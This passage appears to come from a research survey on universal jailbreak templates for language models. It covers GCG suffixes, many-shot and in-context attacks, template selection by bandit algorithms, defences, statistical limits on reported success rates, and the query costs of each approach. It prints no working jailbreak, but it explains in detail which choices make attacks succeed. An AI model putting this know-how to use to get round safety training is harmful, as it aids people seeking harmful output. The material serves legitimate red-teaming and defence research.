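minimise over s: Σ Lⱼ(qⱼ, s), where Lⱼ = −log P(answer to qⱼ begins with agreement)

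The search starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all those already included. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than optimising for every request from the start.

GCG produced one suffix per model from 25 requests, and each suffix was tested on 100 held-out ones. The attack success rate (ASR) was 100% on the training requests and 98% on the held-out ones for Vicuna, and 88% and 84% for Llama-2. AutoPrompt, an earlier optimiser, nearly matched GCG on Vicuna but reached only 35% on held-out requests for Llama-2. The small gap between GCG's training and test results suggests that its suffixes were not just fitted to the 25 training requests. However, all 125 requests came from AdvBench, and SeqAR's results show that changing the source can matter a lot.

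On Llama-2, the shared suffix did better than suffixes optimised separately for each request, which worked on 56% of 100 requests. A perfect per-request search would do at least as well as the shared suffix, because it could always choose that suffix. The actual search must have missed suffixes that work.

A lower loss also does not guarantee a higher ASR. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Say No*, sampled 50 suffixes at every 25th step of a 500-step GCG run and measured the ASR of each. The suffix with the lowest loss did not have the highest ASR, either at the last step or over the whole run. They suggest this happens because the loss is averaged over the words of the desired opening. The average can be low while the first word is still likely to begin a refusal, and the first word largely determines how the answer continues.

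Ben-Tov and Sharif compared strings optimised for one request with strings optimised for ten, again on 100 held-out requests. Training on ten raised the scores of most variants that didn't use the handwritten template. They also changed the search's target text, replacing the generic agreeable opening with the start of an answer from a copy of the model that had its refusals removed. With ten training requests in both cases, this raised the median score to about 2.9 times that of the standard method.

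### A set of prompts instead of one

If no single template covers every request, an attacker can look for several that cover different ones. Hsu, Su and Chen (2025), in *Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts*, make this the objective of their method, JUMP. In the notation used here, the aim is to choose a set S of templates that maximises

(1/n) × Σ max over T in S of J(qᵢ, M(T(qᵢ)))

This is union success on the training requests. Hsu and colleagues replace the judge with a loss like GCG's. When S contains one template, the formula reduces to the ordinary template objective.

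Rather than optimising this formula directly, JUMP keeps 50 prompts and gives each a random batch of 20 training requests. In each round it extends a few of the prompts with text from a language model and keeps the extensions with the lowest average loss on their own batch. No step checks whether a prompt works on requests where the others fail, so any tendency for the prompts to work on different requests has to come from the random batches.

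The results still favour a set over one prompt. Hsu and colleagues adapted the method on which JUMP is based to find one universal prompt, and compared the two on held-out requests, with Llama Guard as the judge:

| Method | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| One universal prompt | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| JUMP, one try per request | 26.0% | 19.2% |
| JUMP, up to ten tries per request | 47.1% | 39.4% |

The 26.0% in the middle row is the ASR of JUMP's set of 50 prompts combined with a method of choosing from it. For each request, JUMP ranks all 50 prompts by the target model's loss and tries the top one, so different requests get different prompts. Ranking them requires access to the target model's output probabilities, which commercial services often don't give. Any one of the 50 prompts used for every request would probably have a lower ASR.

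The choice of judge matters at least as much. The single universal prompt had a 43.3% success rate on Llama-2 when judged by a rule that looks for refusal phrases, more than six times its rate when judged by Llama Guard.

Hsu and colleagues also made a version that starts from their own handwritten templates and favours more natural text. It raised the ten-try ASR on Llama-3 to 64.4% but lowered the one-try ASR on Llama-2 to 12.5%. GPTFuzzer and another rival method also tended to do best when they started from these templates, so, as with the filler control, much of the success was due to the starting text.

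More recent work still relies on small sets of templates. *NeuronFuzz* (2026) optimises shared templates for 100 requests over 20 rounds, using the average of a "safety alarm" score instead of the judge's verdicts. The best five templates together reached a success rate of at least 90% on four models and 82% on Gemma-4-E4B-it. This is good evidence that a few templates can cover most of a request set on current open models, but weaker evidence about any single template.

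### How little a small test proves

Suppose that a template works on a share p of all the requests in some large population, and that researchers test it on n requests drawn at random. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far the measured ASR p̂ is likely to be from p:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives a 95% margin of error of

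ε = √(ln 40 / 2n)

The margin is about 25 percentage points for 30 requests and about 7 for 400. Halving the margin takes four times as many requests.

This assumes that the researchers settled on the template before seeing the test results. If they try m templates on the same requests and report the best, the margin has to hold for all m at once, and ln 40 becomes ln 40m:

| Test requests | Margin for one template chosen in advance | Margin for the best of 100 templates |
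|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 points | 46 points |
| 30 | 25 points | 37 points |
| 50 | 19 points | 29 points |
| 100 | 14 points | 20 points |
| 400 | 7 points | 10 points |

The extra error mainly makes the winning template's score too high, because the winner has usually benefited from luck as well as being a good template. If 100 templates each have a 50% chance of working on any request, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one of them scores 75% or more on the same 20 requests is nearly 90%.

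With these margins, SeqAR's mean of 79% on 30 held-out requests is compatible with anything from 54% upwards, so it can't show whether the template did worse than the 85% it reached in training. Hoeffding's inequality is cautious, but even the usual approximation for a rate near 80% gives a margin of about 15 points, which is still too wide. The 470 remaining AdvBench requests give a much more precise estimate of 81%, with a margin of 6 points. The drop from 81% to 70% on HarmBench is real, because the gap is 11 points and the margin for a difference between sets of these sizes is about 9 points.

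GPTFuzzer's 60% on Llama-2 is the success rate of the best of about 500 templates on the same 100 questions. The formula gives a margin of 22 points, so the true rate could be below 40%. Even this margin is too narrow, because the formula assumes the candidates were all listed beforehand, while GPTFuzzer built its later templates from ones that had scored well on those same questions. Choosing the template on one set of requests and testing it on another, as Zou and colleagues did, avoids the problem. Their 84% on Llama-2 has the ordinary margin of 14 points. Maple and colleagues recommend reporting every variant's ASR along with the best, the mean and the union. This shows readers how many candidates the best one was chosen from, but it can't replace a fresh test set.

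Even a template that works on 100 out of 100 random requests could fail on up to 3% of the population they were drawn from, at the same level of confidence. These margins apply only to that population, so testing SeqAR on more AdvBench requests would not have revealed its lower ASR on HarmBench.

The target model's answers also vary by chance. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) scored ten answers to each prompt in a set, and for nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. Hoeffding's margin already covers this variation if researchers collect one answer per request. It doesn't cover repeated attempts, so an attacker who resends a prompt after a refusal may succeed more often than the ASR suggests. Yang and colleagues set their target models to give the same answer every time, which makes a test repeatable but hides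 how much a second try would help.

These margins also apply to cut-offs for calling a jailbreak universal. Timm and colleagues use 72 requests per area of misuse, which gives a margin of 16 points, so a jailbreak that just passes their 75% cut-off may have a true success rate of about 60%, as scored by their judge. They found many jailbreaks that passed for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing more requests would make the result for Grok and Gemini more precise. The result for Claude and GPT depends mostly on how well they searched, so they treat the money they spent on the search as a minimum for what an attacker using their method would need.

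## Experiments with example exchanges in the prompt

A template can also consist mostly of example exchanges, each pairing a harmful request with an answer that complies, and the new request comes at the end. The number of examples and the subjects they cover then matter more than the exact wording.

### How examples act as a template

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. After a few English words, each followed by its French translation, a model will translate the next English word. Such a prompt has the form

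[x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₖ, yₖ, x]

and the model continues it with a y to match x. In a jailbreak, x₁ to xₖ are harmful requests and y₁ to yₖ are compliant answers. These k pairs are the demonstrations, and unlike SeqAR's scored examples they go to the target model. They stay fixed while the last item changes, so in the earlier notation

T(q) = [x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, q]

The attacker usually writes the demonstrations as an invented conversation in which the assistant has already complied k times, and sends it with the new request as one query. The model is meant to continue the pattern of compliance, so the examples need not be about the same subject as the new request. The more the subjects can differ, the more universal the template is.

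### The In-Context Attack

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, named this method the In-Context Attack. They listed universality among its advantages, because an attacker can prepare the demonstrations once and reuse them for any request. They used "universal" in the loosest sense, which concerns only the form of the prompt.

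The researchers picked 20 AdvBench requests at random and used GCG on Vicuna to get harmful answers to them. They did this three times and averaged the results. Gaps in the table mark prompts too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

| Examples | Vicuna, AdvBench | Llama-2, AdvBench | Qwen, AdvBench | GPT-4, AdvBench | GPT-4, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
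| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 11% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 1% | 12% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 46% | 32% |
| 15 | 89% | | 55% | 79% | 55% |
| 20 | | | | 81% | 65% |

GPT-4 appears immune with five examples in the prompt, but with ten it complies with almost half of the AdvBench requests. A test that uses only a few examples can therefore badly understate the risk.

The AdvBench figures may overstate universality, because the examples came from the same collection as the test requests and some test requests may closely resemble an example. HarmBench is a better test of unseen requests. With as many examples as would fit, the ASR on HarmBench was 62% for Vicuna, 50% for Llama-2 and 53% for Qwen. Vicuna's ASR fell the most from AdvBench, by 27 points, though HarmBench also has different kinds of requests and a different judge.

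### Examples of refusal as a defence

The same paper also uses example exchanges as a defense. In the In-Context Defense, the developer puts one or two harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, ahead of the user's prompt. Two such examples cut the ASR of GCG suffixes made on other models from 60% to 4% on Vicuna, and PAIR's ASR on GPT-4 from 20% to 2%. The defense was less effective against PAIR on Vicuna, where ASR fell from 59% to 48%. It was also less effective when GCG optimised its suffixes with the refusals already in place, with average ASR on three open models falling from 65% to 40%.

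The defence is weaker when the In-Context Attack uses more harmful examples. With two example refusals placed before the attack, one harmful example worked on 1% of requests to Vicuna, but ten worked on 56%, compared with 87% without the defence.

Wei and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why a defender might need fewer examples than an attacker. They treat the model as a mixture of a harmful and a safe way of answering, with weight λ on the harmful one. The model's expected harmfulness comes within ε of the purely harmful level if the number of harmful examples is at least

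k = (1/Δ) × (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

Δ measures how clearly each example distinguishes the two ways of answering. For the defence, 1 − λ replaces λ. Safety training makes λ small, so ln(1/λ) is large and ln(1/(1 − λ)) is close to zero. With λ = 0.001, ε = 0.1 and Δ = 1, the attacker needs ten examples and the defender needs three. The result assumes that context changes only the balance between the two ways of answering, which is a strong simplification.

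### Whether a few examples are enough

In their review of earlier work, Hsu and colleagues dismiss attacks based on demonstrations as less effective than other methods. That judgment is reasonable when the prompt contains only a few plain examples and the model is well trained. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) got success rates near zero with such prompts on Llama-2 in *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*.

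The researchers then formatted the examples more like the target model's own conversation format and searched a pool of examples for a combination that suited each request. The search swaps one example at a time and keeps the swap if it makes a compliant opening more likely. With four examples and the new formatting alone, the attack worked on 26% of 50 requests to Llama-2. Adding the search raised this to 96%, or 94% when the prompt also contained two refusals from the In-Context Defense. The search achieved little on Llama-2 without the new formatting.

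The 96% comes from a search that chooses demonstrations separately for each request, so it does not measure how well one template works across requests. The search scores up to 1,024 combinations in each of three attempts. The 26% is closer to what a fixed block of demonstrations would achieve, although in both cases a request counts as a success if any of three attempts worked.

An attacker who wants to keep the block fixed can add more examples instead.

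### Many-shot jailbreaking

Early chat models could take in about 4,000 tokens at once, too few for more than 10 or 20 demonstrations. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, used the longer context windows of later models to include hundreds. A model without safety training wrote the examples, and a classifier that was about 98% accurate on labelled answers decided whether the target had refused. These are the ASRs for Claude 2.0 in four categories of misuse:

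| Examples | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The best evidence that demonstrations can be an effective attack comes from Anil and colleagues, who conclude that ordinary safety training works against prompts with few example exchanges but fails against prompts with many. The attack success rate was still rising at the longest prompts they tried, which were nearly 70,000 tokens.

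The block of examples changed from question to question, so each figure averages over many templates and estimates how well a randomly assembled block would do on that category. The best fixed block would do at least as well, but the experiment did not include a search for it.

### The power law

To see progress before it shows up in the ASR, Anil and colleagues also measured how probable the model found particular harmful answers. With n examples, the average followed the formula

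−E[log P(harmful answer)] = C × n^(−α) + K

A lower value means the harmful answer is more likely. C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly extra examples lower it, and K is a floor that remains however many examples the attacker adds. If K is zero, the formula gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, where C determines the intercept and α the slope.

The two parameters matter in different ways for defence. With K at zero, bringing the value down to some level L takes

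n = (C / L)^(1/α)

examples. If α is 0.5, a defence that doubles C forces the attacker to use four times as many examples. If α is 0.25, it takes 16 times as many. Either way, a long enough prompt still works. To stop the attack at every length, a defence has to bring α close to zero or raise K.

Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a larger α, so they picked up the harmful pattern from fewer examples. The same kind of curve described in-context learning on harmless tasks such as trivia and logic questions. If the attack and harmless in-context learning share a mechanism, it may be hard to prevent the attack without damaging a useful ability. The curve also counts against the theorem from the In-Context Attack, which implies that the remaining gap should shrink exponentially as examples are added. Under a power law, the gap shrinks much more slowly, so later examples seem to add less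 than the theorem implies.

### When the examples cover other topics

A useful template has to work on subjects its examples don't cover, because an attacker who already had harmful answers on the subject of every request would have little need for a jailbreak. Anil and colleagues tested this with deceptive requests to Claude 2.0. The attack failed when all the examples came from the discrimination category, but when they came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as with examples of deception. Anil and colleagues suggest that a long and varied enough prompt could therefore be a "universal" jailbreak.

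The paper's appendix repeats the test for all four categories, each time leaving out examples from the category of the request, and shows that deception was a favourable case. Success fell in most categories, although it still rose as the number of examples grew. Varied examples therefore help a template work on new subjects, but usually with a lower success rate. The test also used a different mix of examples for each category, so it did not test the same block of examples on all four.

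Another group within the same team ran a broader test on Claude 2.0, with 200 HarmBench requests in six categories. With 128 examples of mixed subjects, the ASR was 31%, compared with 2% for PAIR, the best earlier attack on that benchmark. Examples from the request's own category helped, especially when there were few of them. The categories with the lowest ASRs also had the fewest examples in the prompts, which may explain part of the difference between categories.

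Later studies differ on how much the choice of subjects matters. *PANDAS* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2025) searched for the best mix of 12 subjects for each HarmBench category. Mixes of several subjects still did well, as in the earlier result, but the best proportions varied by category. An attacker who tunes the mix this way therefore needs a template for each category rather than one template for all requests.

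Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found no consistent advantage for varied examples over examples on one subject. In their tests on Llama and Qwen models, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, even harmless exchanges and meaningless filler often worked as well as harmful examples. They conclude that prompt length matters most. But these prompts also opened with a separate jailbreak instruction, and the models largely resisted when a safe instruction replaced it. The experiment may therefore show that long prompts make models more vulnerable to that instruction, without testing whether a pattern of compliance carries over between subjects. Kim and colleagues suggest that their results may also differ from those of Anil and colleagues because they took their examples from public datasets, while Anil and colleagues generated new ones.

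### Training against long prompts

Anil and colleagues found that neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning reduced α. Both raised the intercept, so the attack needed more examples but still worked. Training directly on many-shot prompts that ended in harmless answers had the same effect. Those training prompts had up to ten examples, and the test after supervised training used up to 30.

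Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found the opposite on Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 conversations, a mix of ordinary ones and many-shot attacks that ended with the right response. They also tested a filter that removes the tags marking who is speaking, so that an attacker has to invent substitutes. Fine-tuning greatly flattened the slope, and attacks with 48 examples almost never succeeded. The model also became less likely to refuse harmless requests.

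The two results may be compatible, because training may work well up to the prompt lengths it covers and less well beyond them. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with up to 65 examples and tested on attacks with up to 48, which is within the range used in training. Anil and colleagues tested prompts up to three times as long as those they had trained on.

Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that, on one of their datasets, the jailbreak would start to work on the fine-tuned model at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They treat a prompt of that length as infeasible because they say the model's context window is 8,192 tokens. But Kim and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 on prompts four times as long, so an attacker could try a 32,000-token prompt.

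### Changing the prompt instead

A developer can also add text around the user's message. Anil and colleagues placed 20 refusals before a 205-example attack, and the ASR fell only from 61% to 54%. Written warnings before and after the attack reduced the ASR to 2%. They did not measure whether the warnings made the model less useful for legitimate requests.

The position of the added text may matter. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a single example of refusal after the user's request. They tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two small open models, against many-shot jailbreaking and three other attacks that build up a misleading context. They report a substantially lower ASR with little loss of general ability. If one refusal at the end works better than 20 at the start, the number of refusals can't be the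 main factor. But the two studies used different models, and no experiment has isolated the effect of position.

### Results on later models

Plain many-shot jailbreaking still worked on some open models from 2024, though not in the steady way it had on Claude 2.0. Ma, Pan and Farahmand ran it on all 520 AdvBench requests, with Llama Guard as the judge, and counted a success if any of three attempts worked:

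| Examples | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 34.2% |
| 32 | 31.9% | 8.9% | 32.1% |
| 64 | 45.0% | 10.6% | 36.2% |
| 128 | 41.9% | 11.0% | 32.9% |

On GLM-4, eight examples did about as well as 128. On Llama-3.1, the ASR peaked at 64, even though Meta had trained the model specifically against long-prompt attacks. The tuned mix of subjects and some changes to the invented dialogue raised the peak ASR to 74%.

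Examples can also strengthen other attacks. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* describes a method that tries variations of a prompt until one works. Adding many-shot examples let it reach the same ASR on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28 times faster. This is evidence that examples still had an effect on a newer commercial model, but the combined method has to search separately for each request.

None of these studies tested the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear how well a fixed block of examples works on them. On commercial services, the plain method also requires developer access, because ordinary chat apps don't let users insert invented assistant replies. A long series of harmful exchanges also gives a safety classifier many chances to detect the attack.

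## Direct comparisons of the two approaches

Several studies have tested templates and per-request search on the same target models, with conflicting results about which works better. PAIR performed far better than ten popular templates in Chao and colleagues' tests, but Yang and colleagues found that a single SeqAR template performed far better than PAIR on Llama-2 and about as well on GPT-4.

### Two conflicting tables

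| Comparison | Method | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues | Ten popular templates, mean | 0% | 20% | 3% |
| | PAIR | 4% | 51% | 48% |
| Yang and colleagues | SeqAR template | 92% | 86% | 60% |
| | PAIR | 10% | 75% | 62% |

Chao and colleagues also tested Vicuna and Gemini Pro. The templates averaged 56% on Vicuna, where PAIR reached 88%, and 17% on Gemini Pro, where PAIR reached 73%.

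The biggest difference between the two comparisons is the quality of the templates. Chao and colleagues used the same ten templates, all shared online, on every model. Yang and colleagues made a separate template for each target model, using 2,400 queries per template. PAIR can therefore outperform typical popular templates but do worse than a template made for the target model.

Chao and colleagues warn that their comparison isn't entirely fair, because they picked the ten most successful templates on the website. That favours the templates, but two other choices favour PAIR. The table gives the mean of the ten templates instead of the best one, and PAIR gets up to 90 tries per request while each template gets one. On GPT-4, though, extra tries can't explain PAIR's lead. A mean of 3% over 100 requests is about 30 successes for all ten templates combined. Even if no two templates worked on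 the same request, together they succeeded on at most about 30% of requests (35% allowing for rounding), compared with PAIR's 48%. On Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, the templates' means are high enough that trying all ten in turn might have worked as well as PAIR.

The two studies also used different versions of GPT-4, from June 2023 and January 2024, and the success of well-known templates can depend heavily on the version. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 methods, including templates that people had shared online, on the same 400 text requests. Between the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, the templates' average ASR fell from 24.5% to 2.8%. PAIR's fell only from 46.8% to 35.0%, and the ASR of plain requests with no jailbreak rose from 21.3% to 33.0%. On the newer version, putting a request into a known template made a refusal much more likely than sending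 it plain. OpenAI may have trained the model to recognise such templates.

The maximum answer length also differed, at 150 tokens in Chao and colleagues' tests and 4,096 in Yang and colleagues'. Mazeika and colleagues found that answer length alone can change an ASR by up to 30% when the judge looks for refusal phrases. A short limit would probably hurt SeqAR in particular, because its characters answer one after another and the later ones might not get to answer.

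For their main table, Yang and colleagues copied PAIR's figures from Chao and colleagues' earlier results, which used 50 AdvBench requests and GPT-4 as the judge. The change of judge seems to matter little, because SeqAR's template also scored 62% on GPT-4 when Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the answers. SeqAR had trained on 20 of the 50 test requests, but this doesn't matter much either, because its templates did almost as well on the other 30, as shown earlier.

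Yang and colleagues did run PAIR themselves on three newer models, along with GPTFuzzer:

| Method | Llama-3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqAR template | 40% | 50% | 78% |
| GPTFuzzer template | 38% | 56% | 62% |
| PAIR | 16% | 46% | 16% |

This is better evidence for templates than the main table because one team ran all three methods. Both kinds of template beat PAIR on every model, although SeqAR's lead on GPT-4o is only two requests out of 50. PAIR may also have underperformed here, since Mehrotra and colleagues got 78% with it on GPT-4o, though they used a different judge.

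### The risk of copied figures

Yang and colleagues also compare SeqAR's results on HarmBench, where every request was new to its templates, with published figures for PAIR. SeqAR's template succeeded on 74% of requests to Llama-2, compared with 9% for PAIR, and on 51% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 39%. But a quarter of HarmBench's requests ask for copyrighted text, and Mazeika and colleagues count these as successes only if the answer contains the text. None of the 16 methods they tested did this for more than about 3% of such requests to Llama-2. If SeqAR's template was scored by the same rule and did no better on these requests, it would have needed to succeed on about 98% of the others to reach 74%.

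Yang and colleagues used their own judge, which was probably more lenient. If it wrongly accepted an answer to every copyright request, the template's true ASR would be 49% on Llama-2 and 26% on GPT-4. The template would still lead on Llama-2, but might not on GPT-4.

*TASO* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) makes a plainer error by comparing results on different types of request for one model, SOLAR. It tests its own method on 50 of HarmBench's standard requests, which are short and self-contained, and takes its comparison figures from earlier papers. All 16 of the SOLAR figures it takes from HarmBench are for contextual requests, which come with a passage of background text. Contextual requests were generally easier to jailbreak. For example, PAIR's ASR on SOLAR was 79% on contextual requests and 68.5% on standard ones.

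### One algorithm used both ways

HarmBench includes a better-controlled comparison, because Mazeika and colleagues ran GCG with a separate suffix for each request and with one shared suffix, using the same requests and the same judge.

| Target model | A suffix for each request | One shared suffix | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 32.5% | 21.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama-2 13B | 30.0% | 11.3% | 2.8% |
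| Llama-2 70B | 37.5% | 10.8% | 2.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | 65.5% | 61.5% | 24.3% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5% | 61.6% | 61.3% |
| Mean of 19 open models | 54.3% | 45.0% | 29.4% |

Using a separate suffix for each request helps most on the models that refuse most. On Llama-2 70B, separate suffixes worked more than three times as often as the shared suffix, while on Vicuna 7B the difference was four percentage points. On SOLAR, plain requests did just as well, so the suffixes contributed nothing, even though the shared suffix scored higher than the separate ones.

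The Llama-2 results contradict those of Zou and colleagues, whose shared suffix did better than their separate ones. Their requests came from AdvBench. When Mazeika and colleagues removed requests that meant the same thing, they found only 58 distinct ones among its 520. Many held-out AdvBench requests are therefore close to the 25 that a suffix already works on. HarmBench's requests are more varied, so one suffix has to work on a wider range of them. The repetition in AdvBench also makes SeqAR's 81% on the remaining 470 requests weaker evidence of universality than it looks.

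HarmBench gives each method the requests it will be tested on. The shared suffix's 45% ASR therefore measures how well one suffix can fit known requests, and its ASR on new requests could be lower.

The published averages for the other methods cover different sets of models. PAIR's average of 40.7%, for example, includes ten models on which GCG has no result. Recalculating the averages for the 19 models in the table gives a fairer ranking:

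| Method | What changes between requests | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, separate suffixes | The suffix | 54% |
| AutoDAN | The wording of a handwritten prompt | 52% |
| PAIR | The whole prompt | 46% |
| GCG, shared suffix | Nothing | 45% |
| Templates shared online | Nothing | 34% |
| Plain request | Nothing | 29% |

On average, one optimised suffix did about as well as PAIR's separate searches for each request. The templates shared online, averaged across the whole set, did only five points better than asking directly, though the best one may have done much better.

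AutoDAN, an evolutionary method, starts from handwritten jailbreak prompts and rewrites them separately for each request. It beat the unchanged templates by 18 points, which suggests that adapting handwritten prompts to each request helps. On the three Llama-2 models, however, neither AutoDAN nor the templates exceeded 3%, so adapting handwritten prompts helped little where the templates almost never worked.

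### Handwritten text and optimised strings

In Ben-Tov and Sharif's filler test, described earlier, most of the success came from the handwritten template, which scored 72% without an optimised string. They optimised 45 strings inside the template, from 15 requests and three random starting points, and all of them scored above 60%.

Even without the template, starting the optimiser from a short handwritten instruction instead of random tokens more than doubled the median universality of its strings, although the results varied more from run to run. Changing the optimiser's loss brought no consistent gain.

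Wang and colleagues criticise the same template for forcing every answer into one format, which doesn't suit tasks such as writing an email. If they are right, its 72% may depend partly on the kinds of request in the test. Their method, TASO, starts every request from another fixed template. If that fails, it alternates between optimising a suffix and adding template instructions that forbid the target's latest ways of refusing.

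TASO counts as per-request search, but it hardly searches on easy targets. Against Vicuna on AdvBench, it averaged 1.1 queries per request and succeeded on 98%. It must have stopped at its starting template almost every time, so this result is evidence that a fixed template works well against Vicuna. Against Llama-3-70B, however, it averaged nearly 28,000 queries per AdvBench request and succeeded on 84%.

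### Choosing among known jailbreaks

An attacker may not need to make a template, because many are already public. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) studied how well someone without expertise could choose among 70 known jailbreaks, some of them templates and others fixed rules for rewriting a request. The targets were 15 open models with up to 120 billion parameters.

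Shukla and colleagues treat choosing a jailbreak as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. For each training request, their method picks one jailbreak, sends one query and records whether the jailbreak worked. It becomes more likely to pick jailbreaks that have succeeded. The researchers trained the method on 9,036 requests and tested its learned preferences on 1,239 new ones. Trying every jailbreak on every training request would have taken more than 630,000 queries.

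Plain requests already succeeded 44% of the time on these models, and the best single jailbreak averaged 73% across them. In a stricter version of the test, the method learned from five of six subject areas, such as finance and healthcare, and faced requests from the sixth:

| Learning algorithm | Takes the request into account? | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted majority (sees all 70 results each time) | No | 86.2% |
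| Thompson sampling | No | 84.6% |
| EXP3 | No | 73.0% |
| LinUCB | Yes | 69.7% |
| SquareCB | Yes | 54.1% |
| LinearCB | Yes | 47.2% |

Shukla and colleagues describe the learned choice as better than the best single jailbreaks, but that holds only for jailbreaks ranked by their average over all 15 models. An algorithm that ignores the request picks jailbreak j with some fixed probability wⱼ, so its expected success rate is a weighted average:

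Σ wⱼ U(j) ≤ max U(j)

Thompson sampling can't be expected to beat the best single jailbreak for a given model. Its gain comes from matching the jailbreak to the model. On the 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, for instance, it reached 49%, while the jailbreak with the best overall average reached 6%.

The same inequality makes these results good evidence for universality. If a weighted average of single jailbreaks reaches 86%, the best one for each model and subject must average at least 86%. However, the models were often willing to answer these requests without a jailbreak.

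### Differences between requests

The subject of a request made little difference to which jailbreak worked. Leaving a subject out of training changed no algorithm's average by more than about six points, and Thompson sampling scored between 82% and 88% on every subject. The three algorithms that used a numerical summary of each request's meaning all did worse than those that ignored it. Shukla and colleagues suspect a poor fit between these summaries and the way the algorithms used them, so a better summary might still help.

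However, requests differ in which jailbreaks work on them. When the method could try five different jailbreaks on each request, the share of requests on which at least one worked averaged as much as 97% across models. The target models always gave their most likely answer, so repeating a prompt would have changed nothing, and the extra successes had to come from different jailbreaks. Some may be errors by the judge, which was about 95% accurate and had five chances to accept a bad answer. Even so, another known jailbreak seems to work on many of the requests that resist a model's best template.

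Success also depends on how technical a request sounds. Shukla and colleagues labelled requests as complex if writing them took specialist knowledge. Without a jailbreak, complex requests succeeded 50% of the time and simple ones 39%. Across the 70 jailbreaks, the difference averaged about nine percentage points, and it was 26 for one of them. A template can therefore look more or less universal depending on the test's mix of simple and complex requests.

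Most public jailbreaks are much less effective than the best ones. In the main test, choosing jailbreaks by Thompson sampling beat choosing them at random by 37 points, which implies that an average jailbreak did only slightly better than a plain request. When Shukla and colleagues kept only the ten worst jailbreaks, random choice succeeded about 20% of the time, less than half as often as a plain request.

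### What each approach costs

The initial cost of making a template pays off only if the attacker has enough requests. Suppose that making a template takes F queries, using it takes t queries per request, and a search takes s queries per request. For n requests, the template costs F + nt and the search costs ns. The two are equal at

n* = F / (s − t)

and the template is cheaper for any larger number of requests. Yang and colleagues report 2,400 queries to make a SeqAR template, one query per request to use it, and 3,000 queries for PAIR to attack 50 requests, or 60 each. The break-even point is therefore 2,400 / 59, so SeqAR is cheaper from the 41st request onwards.

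That calculation ignores how often each method succeeds. If aₜ and aₛ are the ASRs of the template and the search, the break-even number of successes is

m* = F / (s/aₛ − t/aₜ)

In Yang and colleagues' comparison of query counts, SeqAR had an average attack success rate of 79% over Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and PAIR had 49%. At these rates, PAIR needs about 122 queries per success and SeqAR about 1.3 after training, so SeqAR needs fewer queries in total, including training, once there are 20 successes. This is only a rough estimate because the success rates come from the table with copied PAIR figures.

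The break-even point depends heavily on how hard the target is to search. The next table keeps SeqAR at 2,400 queries and varies the search. The PAIR figures come from Chao and colleagues' results, with each failure counted as the full 90 queries, and the TASO figures are Wang and colleagues' averages on HarmBench.

| Search and target | Queries per request | Requests before a template is cheaper |
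|---|---|---|
| TASO on a distilled DeepSeek-R1 | 5.7 | about 510 |
| PAIR on Vicuna | 20 | about 130 |
| PAIR on GPT-4 | 58 | about 42 |
| PAIR on Llama-2 | 89 | about 28 |
| TASO on GPT-4 Turbo | 205 | about 12 |
| TASO on Llama-3-70B | 21,554 | 1 |

These figures assume that 2,400 queries are enough to make a useful template for each target, which may be false for the hardest ones. The output of GPTFuzzer's 50,000-query search would have to be used for about 850 requests before it saved queries over a search that takes 60 queries per request. A public template takes no queries to make, so it saves queries from the first request if it works at all.

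An attacker could also use the same 9,036 queries to choose a public template, by trying all 70 jailbreaks on 129 requests and keeping the best one. Shukla and colleagues object that the 129 requests might be misleading. They searched for and found an ordering of their data in which the chosen jailbreak later scored 5.1%, against 67.2% for Thompson sampling. However, if the 129 requests were drawn at random, such a large mistake would be very unlikely, because the margin of error for the best of 70 is about 18 points.

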